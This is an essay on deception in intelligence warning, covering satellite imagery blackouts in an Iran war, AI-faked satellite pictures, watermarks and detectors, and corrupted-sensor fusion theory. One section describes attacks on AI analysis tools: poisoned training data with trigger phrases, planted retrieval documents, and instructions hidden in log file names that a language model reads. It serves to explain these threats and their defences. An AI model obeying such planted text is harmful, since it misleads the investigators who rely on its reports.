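Planet Labs, an American company with more than 200 satellites, photographs most of the Earth's land once a day. Before the war it usually released its sharpest pictures within a few hours, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on 6 March Planet began to delay new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 11 March it lengthened the delay to two weeks and added Iran. On 4 April it indefinitely stopped releasing images of the region taken from about 9 March onward, with case-by-case exceptions.

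Planet said it had decided on the March delays itself, to keep adversaries from using the pictures to attack allied forces and civilians. In April it told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures of the conflict (Shakil, 2026). Vantor, its main American competitor, also restricted access but said the government had made no such request.

Planet's stated reason explains the two-week delay better than the indefinite one. Ships, aircraft and mobile launchers move, so a two-week-old image is little use for targeting them. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, said that the two-week delay had solved the targeting problem and guessed that embarrassment was the reason for the indefinite one. The officials who could have answered him declined to comment. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used American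 companies' images, and Iran had other suppliers.

In July Planet restored access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, according to Кенер (2026) in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*. The dispute continued, and Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, relayed a New York Times report in November of new American pressure on satellite companies. On 2 December *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reported that companies were restricting images of the Middle East, amid fears in Washington that Iran was using the images to target American bases.

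Investigators can refute a fake by tracing the older picture the forger reused or by producing a genuine new picture of the same place. The first method still works during a blackout, which is why investigators could refute the Bahrain fake so quickly. But it works only if the forger started from a public image, and it shows only that the picture is false, not what happened to the base.

Comparing a suspect picture with a satellite image of the place it claims to show can reveal both whether the picture is fake and whether it shows the right place. After militants attacked the airport at Niamey, in Niger, in January 2026, a picture circulated that appeared to show the terminal on fire. A Vantor satellite had photographed the airport that same day. Vantor's analysts compared the two images and found that the fires were fake and that the picture showed a different airport.

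Analysts also can't learn anything from the absence of a picture during a blackout. Suppose, with invented figures, that commercial images normally reveal a serious strike on a base within two days in 80 per cent of cases. An analyst gives a claimed strike an even chance, and after two days no picture has appeared. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 1.0, so the estimate falls to about 17 per cent. During a blackout, no picture will appear whether or not the strike took place, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 50 per cent until other evidence arrives.

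Other evidence usually arrives, but late. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most because the competing accounts have not yet settled. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that without recent images, Bellingcat could still investigate but had to qualify its findings more carefully. Late evidence delays a newspaper's reporting, but a government deciding how to respond to an attack may have to act within those 72 hours.

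Washington Post reporters got round the blackout by using satellite images that Iran had published of more than a hundred strikes on bases and other sites used by the United States and its partners. The reporters compared these with older Planet images and coarser ones from Copernicus, a European public satellite programme, and judged them genuine. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. They also found ten damaged structures that the Iranian images had left out. The reporters could establish that Iran's images were accurate but incomplete only because they had an independent archive.

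### A fake about a decoy

Another image from the war appeared to show that American or Israeli jets had bombed a decoy, the outline of an aircraft painted on an Iranian airfield. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, noticed that the coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, and AFP detected Google's watermark. Social media posts said Iran had confirmed the trick, but Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral "Satellite" Images* found no Iranian official who had done so.

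The story was plausible because armed forces do use such decoys. Russia painted bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, and Iran has used mock missile launchers. A viewer who believes the picture has a reason to doubt genuine pictures of destroyed Iranian aircraft, since any of those aircraft might be painted decoys. Whoever made the picture could get some of the benefit of a decoy without painting one. Exposing the picture as fake removes a bad reason for thinking Iran has painted decoys, but it doesn't show that Iran has none.

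Fakes make it easier to dismiss genuine evidence, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 175 people. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS says in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) that Iranian opposition media and diaspora accounts dismissed authentic pictures of the victims as AI-generated. They offered no forensic evidence, only objections such as the lighting being too good. Investigators confirmed that the pictures were authentic, but by then the doubts had spread widely.

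False records also gain credibility from the organisations that pass them on. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* describes how pictures from the agency SalamPix reached German image databases through a French agency, Abaca Press. Der Spiegel later removed several that were very likely AI-generated. DW, which had fact-checked other fakes from the war, found that it had also published SalamPix images. An analyst who saw the same picture in Der Spiegel and on DW might have mistaken one source for two.

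### Google's one-day experiment

Whoever made the Bahrain fake had to copy a picture from Google Earth, alter it in another program and post the result. On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator, Nano Banana 2, to Google Earth, so users could alter its pictures without another program. *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026) invited users to zoom in on a place, press "create image" and type what they wanted to see. The generator then altered Google's real picture to match. Google's examples included Pompeii before the eruption, a shopping district on an empty lot in Tokyo and a lakeside cabin.

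AFP tried other requests and obtained fake images of an explosion in Paris, a nuclear site in Iran and a bomb crater in Russia. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and challenged readers to tell them apart. Henk van Ess, a Dutch investigator, worried less about how realistic the fakes were than about where they came from. A fake made in Google Earth "inherits the credibility of the map it was born on", because investigators use Google Earth to check other pictures.

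Google said in its defence that every generated image carried its watermark and that the software refused harmful topics. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports that it also said nobody else would see the images in the main map. The next day, Google withdrew the tool while it worked on "stronger guardrails". NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that the company said professionals had found useful purposes for the tool, but people were also sharing screenshots that appeared to break its rules.

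The critics were right about the safeguards. A screenshot can circulate without the map around it, and the tests showed that the topic filter let through much of what it should have blocked. But some critics overstated the harm to intelligence work. The Federation of American Scientists did not expect such images to start wars or influence targeting, but it feared public panic and a loss of trust in genuine analysis. It also described how a map company could use an image generator to hide a missile silo at a government's request, by replacing it with convincing farmland. Governments now ask companies to blur such sites, which draws attention to them. The Federation thought the fake farmland would not fool a foreign military with its own satellites but could fool outside researchers who rely on public maps.

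### Three routes into machine analysis

A person can check a suspicious picture for details such as parked cars, but when software processes the records first, an adversary may be able to influence its answer without anyone seeing the false material. The adversary can tamper with the model's training data, the sources it looks up, or the data it is given to analyse.

Poisoned training data changes what a model learns. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise launchers from thousands of labelled pictures, and someone adds pictures of launchers with a certain marking, labelled "truck". The classifier may do well in ordinary tests and still overlook launchers with that marking. The same can happen to language models, which learn from text that anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained models of several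 sizes on data containing documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when the phrase appeared in its input. The number hardly changed with model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

That result undermines the hope that a big enough training set will dilute any poison. It is weaker evidence about intelligence analysis, because the attack produced gibberish, which is easy to notice, and the largest model tested, with 13 billion parameters, was small even for 2025. A slanted judgement about one country's army might be harder to implant than gibberish, and would certainly be harder to find.

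Many analysis tools use retrieval, in which the program searches a collection for passages related to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. An adversary who can add documents to the collection can plant some that match a likely question and contain a false answer. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Wei Zou and colleagues added five such texts per question to a database of millions of texts, and the model gave the answer they had chosen about 90 per cent of the time.

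They knew the questions in advance, which is a fairly realistic assumption in strategic warning. A state that is massing troops under cover of an exercise knows that foreign analysts will ask whether the exercise is genuine, and it can publish articles on the subject for months beforehand. It has less control over whether those articles enter the collection, and an agency that admits only vetted sources is much better protected than one that searches the open web.

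Finally, an adversary can write text into the data under analysis. A language model receives its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in the evidence as an instruction. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) describe how this can happen in computer security. They built a decoy store of files on a cloud service, which no legitimate user has reason to open. When an intruder accesses it, a language model reads the logs and writes a report for a human investigator. The logs record the exact file names the intruder requested, so an intruder who guesses that a model will read them could request a name containing an instruction about what to conclude. The decoy makes this easier because it is designed to attract intruders.

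Manivannan and Alharthi's system completely reconstructed nine of ten test intrusions, but none of the ten tested this weakness, and their prototype lacks the defence they recommend. That defence would separate facts the cloud provider recorded, such as the time and the account, from text the intruder could write, and would shorten and mark off the intruder's text before the model sees it. Warning data can be divided similarly. A ship's tracking message contains a name and destination that the crew typed in, while a radar echo from the ship contains no words.

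*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes a public contest that measured how often such attacks work. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents, some through text hidden in material the agents had to read. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3 per cent. Even at that rate, a determined adversary who tries many times could succeed. However, the contestants could see when an attempt had worked, which a foreign intelligence service usually could not.

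### Watermarks, signatures and detectors

Google's watermark, SynthID, is an invisible pattern that its image generators add to their output. Finding it is strong evidence that Google's AI made some part of the picture. The watermark does not show which part, so a genuine photograph sharpened with Google's software might also test positive. Failing to find it proves little, because a forger can use another company's generator or edit the picture by hand.

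The software that looks for the watermark also makes mistakes. BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* reports that one of Google's checking tools found no watermark in the images van Ess had made with Google Earth, and that BBC journalists got Gemini, Google's chatbot, to call their own fakes real. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) repeatedly asked about the same image and got contradictory answers.

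A camera or a satellite operator can instead sign a genuine picture digitally, using a secret key to compute a code from the image file. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one pixel. A valid signature therefore shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery while most genuine pictures are unsigned. Alimardani said in the spring of 2026 that the technology was not yet a factor in the Iran war, because most phones did not sign pictures when taking them and most platforms did not display signature information.

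Satellite images could be easier to protect, because a few companies produce most of them and already record each picture's sensor, time and location. A buyer can check these records against the satellite's published orbit. A satellite that was over Brazil at the stated time could not have photographed Bahrain. But these checks only work if the company is honest. The Federation of American Scientists reports that a Dutch firm once sold it a doctored image of Volkel air base in the Netherlands. If the firm had signed the picture after altering it, the signature would have been valid.

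Detectors are programs trained to tell generated images from real ones, and they work without the cooperation of whoever made the image. They return a probability or score. The European Space Agency (ESA) describes one called Verisat that also highlights the suspicious areas of a satellite image. Geoawesome, a website about mapping technology, notes that detectors often fail on images from a new generator, and that cropping, recompressing or taking a screenshot of an image can remove the traces they rely on.

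Detectors also do badly when fakes are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 pictures reaching an agency is fake, and a detector flags 90 per cent of fakes and 5 per cent of genuine pictures. Of 10,000 pictures, it would flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine ones, so about 85 per cent of its alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if a flag only prompts an analyst to look again. But if the software discards flagged pictures automatically, the agency loses 495 genuine images to remove 90 fakes, and an adversary could increase the loss through anti-simulation.

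All these tools test whether a recording is authentic, but an adversary can still falsify the scene being recorded. Van Ess filmed his screen while he used Google Earth to create a false picture of refugees, then ran the film through a commercial detector. PC Gamer's *Google Earth let me turn my hometown into a warzone* (2026) recounts that the detector rated the clip 99.2 per cent likely to be real. The clip was a real recording of a fake picture on a screen. Similarly, a satellite picture of the painted bombers at Engels-2 could carry a valid signature, match the satellite's orbit and pass every detector.

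## How many false sources does it take to hide the truth?

Investigators could expose the forged radar picture from Bahrain because they had an older picture of the same base. Comparing sources is a good defence when the adversary controls only a few of them. A source is corrupted if the adversary controls what it reports, such as an informant working for the other side or a hijacked sensor. Engineers who design sensor networks have proved how many corrupted sources it takes to hide the truth completely. Their proofs depend on assumptions that fit some warning problems much better than others.

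### Blinding a network of identical sensors

Suppose a government has many identical sensors watching for an attack. Each reports "attack" 90 per cent of the time during an attack and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, and their errors are independent. A fusion centre combines the reports into one estimate. It is told these figures and the share of sensors the adversary controls, but not which ones. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) analysed networks of this kind.

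If the adversary controls a share α of the sensors and reverses all their reports, the proportion of "attack" reports will be

during an attack: 0.9 × (1 − α) + 0.1 × α

otherwise: 0.1 × (1 − α) + 0.9 × α

With 30 per cent of the sensors corrupted, the proportion of "attack" reports is 66 per cent during an attack and 34 per cent otherwise. The likelihood ratio of an "attack" report has fallen from 9 to about 1.9. The gap between the two proportions is 0.8 × (1 − 2α), where α is the fraction of sensors corrupted, so it reaches zero when half are corrupted. Both proportions are then 50 per cent, and the reports look the same whether or not an attack is under way. Kailkhura and colleagues call a centre in this position blind, because it can do no better than rely on its initial probability of attack.

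False sources do serious damage well before that point. Suppose the centre initially puts the chance of attack at 10 per cent and wants enough evidence to raise it to 90 per cent. That evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of 81. In this example, a "no attack" report exactly cancels an "attack" report, so only the difference in their numbers matters.

| Share of sensors corrupted | "Attack" reports during an attack | "Attack" reports otherwise | Surplus of "attack" reports needed | Sensors needed for that surplus in an average attack |
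|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 2 | 3 |
| 30% | 66% | 34% | 7 | 22 |
| 40% | 58% | 42% | 14 | 88 |
| 49% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 138 | about 8,600 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none is enough | none is enough |

*Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* cites an earlier proof that the chance of error can keep falling exponentially as a network grows if, and only if, fewer than half its sensors are corrupted. But a government with 20 satellites cannot launch thousands more, so in practice corrupting 40 per cent of them may be enough to hide the truth.

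An adversary that wants to hide an attack might simply keep its sensors quiet instead of reversing them. This does much less damage. If half the sensors always report "no attack", the proportion of "attack" reports is 45 per cent during an attack and 5 per cent otherwise, and each "attack" report still has a ratio of 9. The general formula is

blinding share = 1 / (p + q)

where p is the fraction of "no attack" findings that the corrupted sensors turn into "attack", and q is the fraction of "attack" findings that they turn into "no attack". Silence alone means p = 0 and q = 1, and the adversary would have to control every sensor. To blind the centre with only half of them, it also has to raise false alarms whenever there is no attack. Egypt's yearly exercises by the Suez Canal had a similar effect on Israeli analysts, though Egypt did not need to corrupt any sensors.

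Silence can still cause a centre that applies a fixed rule to miss attacks. Suppose the centre has 11 sensors and sounds the alarm when at least six report "attack". If five sensors are silent, all six honest ones have to detect the attack, and the centre misses 47 per cent of attacks. If it lowers the threshold to three reports, it misses about 0.1 per cent and raises a false alarm 1.6 per cent of the time. Kailkhura and colleagues proved that when the centre knows the adversary's method and chooses the best threshold against it, an adversary who controls up to half the sensors does the most damage by reversing every report they send.

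An adversary that controls more than half the sensors can hide less by reversing all their reports than by reversing some of them. If 70 per cent of sensors reverse their reports, "attack" reports make up 34 per cent of the total during an attack and 66 per cent when there is no attack. A centre that knows this can reverse every report and recover as much information as it would if only 30 per cent of sensors were corrupted. The adversary can prevent this by reversing only about 71 per cent of the reports from its own sensors, which brings both proportions to 50 per cent.

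One of the assumptions favours the defender too much. Kailkhura and colleagues assumed that corrupted sensors could only reverse their own observations, including mistaken ones, and thought it unrealistic for them to have access to the truth. That makes sense for a radio network, but a government planning an attack knows when the attack will happen. It can make every sensor it controls report "no attack" before the real attack and "attack" at every other time. In the example, it would need to control only 44 per cent of the sensors. If the honest sensors were less accurate, reporting "attack" 70 per cent of the time during an attack and 30 per cent otherwise, 29 per cent would be enough.

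Few adversaries could take over that share of another country's satellites, but taking over a single channel is more feasible. By 1944 British intelligence controlled practically all of Germany's spies in Britain, so German analysts who compared one agent's reports with another's were comparing reports the British had invented.

### Two explanations for the same readings

Many warning questions have more than two possible answers. Analysts may want to know where a ship is, or how many brigades are near a border. Engineers call such unknown quantities the state of a system, and they call the system observable if its readings over time are enough to determine that state. For example, a few radar readings of a ship's position are enough to determine its speed as well.

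In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) proved how much redundancy a system needs to withstand corrupted sensors. They call a system k-sparse observable if, after losing any k sensors, the remaining ones could still determine its state. If an adversary can corrupt up to k sensors, and nobody knows which, the readings are guaranteed to determine the state only if the system is 2k-sparse observable, so it must be able to lose twice as many sensors as the adversary can corrupt.

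Suppose four sensors each measure a ship's distance from port, and the adversary may control up to two of them. Two report 40 kilometres and two report 90. Either pair could be the corrupted one, so the readings can't show which distance is correct. This follows from the rule, because removing 2k = 4 sensors leaves none.

With a fifth sensor, taking away four leaves one, and one honest sensor can give the distance. If the ship is at 40 kilometres and the adversary still controls only two sensors, at least three will report 40. Anyone who believes the ship is at 90 must assume that three sensors are corrupted, which is more than the adversary can control.

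The proof uses the same reasoning. Suppose two different states both fit the readings, each requiring a group of at most k sensors to be corrupted. Removing both groups takes away at most 2k sensors, and the remaining sensors must be uncorrupted under either explanation. Their readings therefore fit both states, so they cannot determine the state, which is impossible if the system is 2k-sparse observable. If the system is not 2k-sparse observable, two states look the same once some set of 2k sensors is removed, and an adversary that controls half of that set can make one state look like the other.

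The sensors also have to measure the right things. Suppose three of the five sensors measure how far east the ship is, and two measure how far north. If the adversary corrupts one of those two, their readings will conflict and nobody can tell which is right. This network therefore cannot withstand even one corrupted sensor out of five.

Detecting an error takes less redundancy than correcting it. If four sensors split two against two, the analyst knows that at least two are false. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) describes the same difference in error-correcting codes, which add redundant digits to a message so a receiver can detect damage or, with more digits, repair it.

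When the 2k condition fails, the analyst may be left with a list of possible states. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes how long that list can be. If the system can lose any k sensors but not any 2k, the list is finite, like the two distances in the four-sensor example. If it cannot even lose k, the list may be infinite, as when the ship has only two sensors and both may be corrupted, so it could be anywhere.

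Tan and colleagues also warn that the state with the most votes may be the adversary's. If three of five sensors are corrupted and all report 90 kilometres, the false distance wins by three to two. But the adversary has to coordinate them. If the three report 15, 90 and 120 kilometres while the two honest sensors both report 40, the true distance gets the most votes. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) proves more generally that a system that falls short of the 2k condition can still recover the state unless the adversary makes enough of the results agree on one false value. A competent intelligence service would presumably coordinate its false reports, so this result is more useful against careless adversaries.

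Tan and colleagues' software controls a machine. In such cases, it chooses an action that would be safe in every state on the list instead of trying to find the true one. Governments may not have such an action, since mobilising could provoke an enemy that was only holding an exercise, and waiting could be disastrous if the attack is real.

These proofs are for linear systems, whose state changes according to simple equations that the analyst already knows. They also assume that readings are free of ordinary error and that the set of corrupted sensors stays the same. Mishra and colleagues allowed for random error, which means that even two uncorrupted sensors will seldom agree exactly, and a small false shift can look like ordinary error. Their method looks for a group of sensors whose readings stay consistent over a long period. If each reading of the ship's distance is typically off by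 2 kilometres, a false shift of 1 kilometre is invisible in a single reading but fairly clear in the average of 100. The researchers ignore any falsification too small to make the estimate less accurate than it would be without an attack. This is sensible for a ship's position, but less so when a small difference matters, such as when judging whether troops have crossed a border.

The 2k rule is a useful check on an intelligence estimate, even though a foreign leadership's intentions are not a linear system. An analyst can list the sources behind a conclusion, ask how many the adversary might plausibly control, and see what remains after removing twice that number.

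### Why more data does not settle which data to trust

The proofs assume that the number of corrupted sensors, or at least an upper limit on it, is known. Analysts have to estimate that number, and the reports themselves may not help.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency runs a network of informants in the neighbouring state and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the adversary controls it. If the network is honest, each report is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If the adversary controls it, every report describes an exercise. The analysts start with a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of attack. Two reports of an exercise lower that to 2.7 per cent, but if all of the first 20 reports describe an exercise, the estimate rises back to 7 per cent. Even during a real exercise, an honest network would produce 20 matching reports only 12 per cent of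 the time, so the unanimity suggests that the adversary controls the network.

A more careful adversary would include some mistakes. If one in ten of its reports described an attack, the full set would look exactly like an honest network's reports on an exercise. The estimate could then not fall below about 2.2 per cent, however many reports arrived. If the analysts had instead put the chance of control at 50 per cent, the lower limit would be 5.3 per cent. Because the reports would look the same either way, the analysts could not use them to tell which figure is right.

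Edward Geist, the RAND researcher who joined Blumenthal in arguing that AI may favour the hider, made a more general version of this argument in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As Herbert Lin of Stanford explains in a review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), an analyst with unreliable data needs a theory of which data to ignore or discount. That theory has to come from outside the data, and any further data that might support it could also be unreliable.

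This is right about any single body of reports, but analysts may still be able to learn whom to trust. Some evidence is much harder to corrupt than the rest, and a small amount of it may be enough. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what can be learned when most of the data may be false. If half the data are genuine and the other half are an exact copy shifted to a different average, nobody can tell which average is right, but an algorithm can still produce a short list of answers that includes one close to the truth.

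The algorithm works because false data that resemble the genuine data cannot move the average far, and false data that differ sharply form a separate cluster, which the algorithm can treat as a separate answer. As the share of genuine data falls, the list of answers gets longer and the answers get less precise. When that share drops from a half to an eighth, the guaranteed bound on the error roughly doubles.

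A few verified data points can then identify the right answer. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of points needed to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 64 answers would need about twice as many as a list of eight. However, the final answer can be no more accurate than the best one on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough answers, which limited what verified data could achieve, and studies how to make the lists more precise.

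The method needs enough genuine data to form a recognisable cluster, so it suits an agency with thousands of ship positions better than one with six reports about a cabinet meeting. It also needs the verified data to be sound, and a state that learns which source its rival trusts most has a good reason to corrupt that source.

### When the true explanation is missing

Lin thinks the worst problem is that people do not know what they do not know. A list of possible answers is no use if it leaves out the true one. The five sensors that split three against two are an example. The analyst concluded that the ship was at 40 kilometres and that two sensors were corrupted. But if there were two ships, all five sensors could be uncorrupted, with three tracking one ship and two tracking the other. The analyst never considered this because the question allowed for only one ship.

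Bayes' rule does not correct the omission, because it only divides probability among the hypotheses the analyst has listed. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that a neighbour is preparing an attack and a 90 per cent chance that it is holding an exercise. Troops then leave their barracks at night and the government shuts down the telephone network. The analysts would expect to see both events together before 1 per cent of attacks and during 0.1 per cent of exercises, so the likelihood ratio is 10 and the probability of attack rises to 53 per cent.

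In fact the neighbour is putting down a coup, and half of all coups would look like this. If the analysts had given a coup even a 5 per cent chance at the start, and reduced the other two hypotheses in proportion, they would now put a coup at 93 per cent and an attack at about 3.5 per cent. They raised a false alarm because their list of hypotheses left out a coup, even though every report was true and their arithmetic was correct.

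The evidence was very unlikely under both of the original hypotheses, which was a clue. A likelihood ratio hides this, since 1 per cent against 0.1 per cent gives the same ratio as 90 against 9. Analysis of competing hypotheses can hide it too, because it produces a favourite even if every hypothesis fits badly. Analysts can guard against this by also asking how probable the evidence was under the best hypothesis. Interpreting the answer takes some judgement, because any sufficiently detailed set of events is improbable.

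Analysts can also add "something else" to their list of hypotheses. This keeps them from becoming too certain, but they cannot calculate a proper likelihood for it, because it does not imply anything about what the troops will do. A deceiver can exploit this by preparing something the other side has not thought of or has ruled out. Stalin expected an ultimatum before any German attack, so the absence of one reassured him.

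### Would a faster computer help?

Geist's second argument would apply even if every sensor reported accurately. Many different arrangements of forces could produce the same sensor data. More sensors rule out some of the false arrangements, but they also give the computer more data to reconcile. In Lin's account, Geist argues that the need for computing power can grow faster than anyone can supply it, so complete knowledge of a battlefield remains unattainable. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of the same book, Karadeniz (2025) likewise takes Geist to mean that the limits come from reasoning under uncertainty and that better tracking technology would not remove them.

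The work of finding corrupted sensors can grow quickly as sensors are added. A simple program would try every possible group of corrupted sensors and check whether the rest agree. If 19 of 40 sensors may be corrupted, there are about 131 billion groups of 19, and a computer that checked a billion groups a second would finish in just over two minutes. With 60 sensors, of which 29 may be corrupted, the same computer would take more than three and a half years, while an answer about incoming missiles is useless after half an hour.

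More efficient programs can skip most of these groups. But the general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) defines the task as finding the state that explains the readings with the fewest corrupted sensors.

Lin admires Geist's book but points out that results of this kind describe the worst case, which commanders may never meet. A system that copes with typical cases could still be very valuable, provided its designers know enough about the problem to be confident that the worst cases will not arise. Lin also notes that finding an approximate solution often takes far less computation than finding the best one. For some problems, an algorithm can guarantee a result within, say, a factor of two of the best,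 as long as its simplifying assumptions hold.

Work on sensor networks supports the point that typical cases take less computing than the worst case. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) presents a program that rules out impossible combinations as it runs. In simulations it was about ten times faster than the alternatives. Tan and colleagues describe an even faster method, which splits the problem into parts and settles each by majority vote. This works when enough sensors cover each part, but the votes become unreliable when corruption is severe, and their version for that situation again takes exponentially more time as the problem grows. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how far AI might surpass human abilities, also lists complexity among the limits on superintelligent systems, but adds that approximate methods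 often perform well with far less computing than the worst case would require.

An adversary makes it less safe to rely on problems being typical, because it can choose decoys and false signals that make the other side's calculation as hard as possible. To do this, it would need to know roughly how the other side's software works and build a hard case out of real trucks and transmitters, which is more difficult than describing one on paper. Lin's condition that designers understand the problem well is therefore harder to meet in war than in most engineering.

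A general who learns that there are between 10 and 20 launchers in a forest can plan for 20. An approximate answer is less useful when the question is whether an attack is coming or the activity is only an exercise. Suppose the explanation of the readings with the fewest corrupted sensors needs four and implies an exercise, while another needs five and implies an attack. A program that only guarantees an answer within a factor of two of the minimum could return either one.

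Geist's complexity argument is therefore strongest against the hope of tracking every missile launcher and submarine at once, which the book sets out to refute. It matters less for warning, where analysts often weigh a few hypotheses and can do the arithmetic by hand. They usually lack trustworthy evidence. If half of a set of identical sensors reverse their reports, even the fastest possible computer could not work out the truth from those reports.

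### What loosens the limits

Each of these limits rests on assumptions about the adversary or the sensors, and a government can sometimes make an assumption false.

Using physically different sensors reduces the number that an adversary can corrupt with a single method. If five identical radars share a software flaw, an adversary that finds it can control all five, and the reassuring rule about two corrupted sensors out of five does not apply. With two radars, two cameras and an observer on the shore, the same flaw gives the adversary control of only the two radars. It can still attack the others separately, but each method takes additional resources. Kailkhura and colleagues mention earlier research in which some sensors take more resources to corrupt than others and the attacker looks for the combination that requires the least. The benefit depends on the sensors failing for different reasons.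 Even a satellite and a radar can share a cause of error, as can AI models built by different companies.

A protected channel relaxes the assumption that nobody knows which sources are honest. In the four-sensor example, an analyst who knew that one particular sensor was honest could break the tie. Charikar and colleagues' method uses verified data for the same purpose. However, a protected channel doesn't prevent an adversary from placing a decoy in front of the sensor. The adversary may also corrupt the centre itself, a possibility that Kailkhura and colleagues exclude. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion* mentions a scheme in which witnesses use cryptographic codes to confirm the centre's result.

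An adversary is more limited in what it can make its sources report when faking a signal would require a sacrifice. In Shoukry and Tabuada's proof, a corrupted sensor can report anything without the attacker giving anything up, which is realistic for a hacked radar but not for an army. Egypt sacrificed almost nothing by announcing in October 1973 that it had released 20,000 reservists, but actually sending them home would have weakened its attack. In the earlier example, the neighbour had a 10 per cent chance of attacking, and suspicious analysts learned almost nothing from its announcement alone. If they can confirm that the soldiers have gone home, and expect this before only 5 per cent of attacks but after 90 per cent of exercises, the probability of attack falls to about 0.6 per cent. An adversary with enough at stake may still make the sacrifice, so analysts have to weigh what it would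 give up against what it would gain from the deception.

A centre that receives repeated reports from the same sensors does not have to judge each event in isolation. Kailkhura and colleagues note that it could learn the share of corrupted sensors by watching their reports over time. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) studies how a centre can judge a series of events together and isolate the sensors that keep disagreeing with the joint result. Identifying corrupted sensors is easy if the truth about each event comes out later. Over ten exercises and test launches, an honest sensor in the first example would be right about nine times, and one that reversed its reports would be right about once.

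This works only if a corrupted source gives false reports often enough for someone to notice. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion* assumes that corrupted sensors may behave honestly for a while to avoid detection. Spies have long used the same method, passing on true information until the other side trusts them. An adversary that plans only one surprise attack can leave its sources honest for years, and their excellent record will make the one false report more convincing.

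## Can missile warning tell an attack from a false alarm?

Missile warning officers check for an attack with two kinds of sensor, a practice called dual phenomenology, so that they don't depend on a single source an adversary might corrupt. To deceive them, an adversary would have to fake a rocket's heat and its radar echoes at the same time. But the officers have at most half an hour to judge an alarm, and every alarm of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false.

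### How satellites and radars confirm a launch

Shortly after a missile lifts off, an infrared satellite detects the heat of its motor, and software compares that heat with records of earlier launches. US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated two false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes what should happen after this comparison.

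A ground radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes off the missile itself to track its path and estimate its target. The radar can't detect objects below the horizon, so it picks up an intercontinental missile several minutes after the satellite does. Such a missile flies for about 30 minutes, but one launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner.

The two kinds of sensor tend to make different mistakes. Sunlight on clouds can look like a rocket motor to an infrared satellite, but it returns no radar echo. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. An infrared satellite would not have confirmed that report, because there was no rocket plume to detect.

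Confirmation is not available everywhere. In *On the Precipice*, a study of American nuclear command systems, Hayes (2026) notes that the United States has closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels part of the way round the Earth in orbit and could approach from the south. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction rated satellites or radars green if they covered at least 75 per cent of a threat area, so a green rating could leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered. Hayes also doubts that a system built around ballistic missiles can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones, which do not leave a large rocket plume high in the atmosphere.

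### One set of satellites, two standards

The same instruction requires unambiguous warning of a nuclear attack on the United States, but for shorter-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, it allows more false reports so that warnings arrive faster. Commanders call this faster kind "assured" warning.

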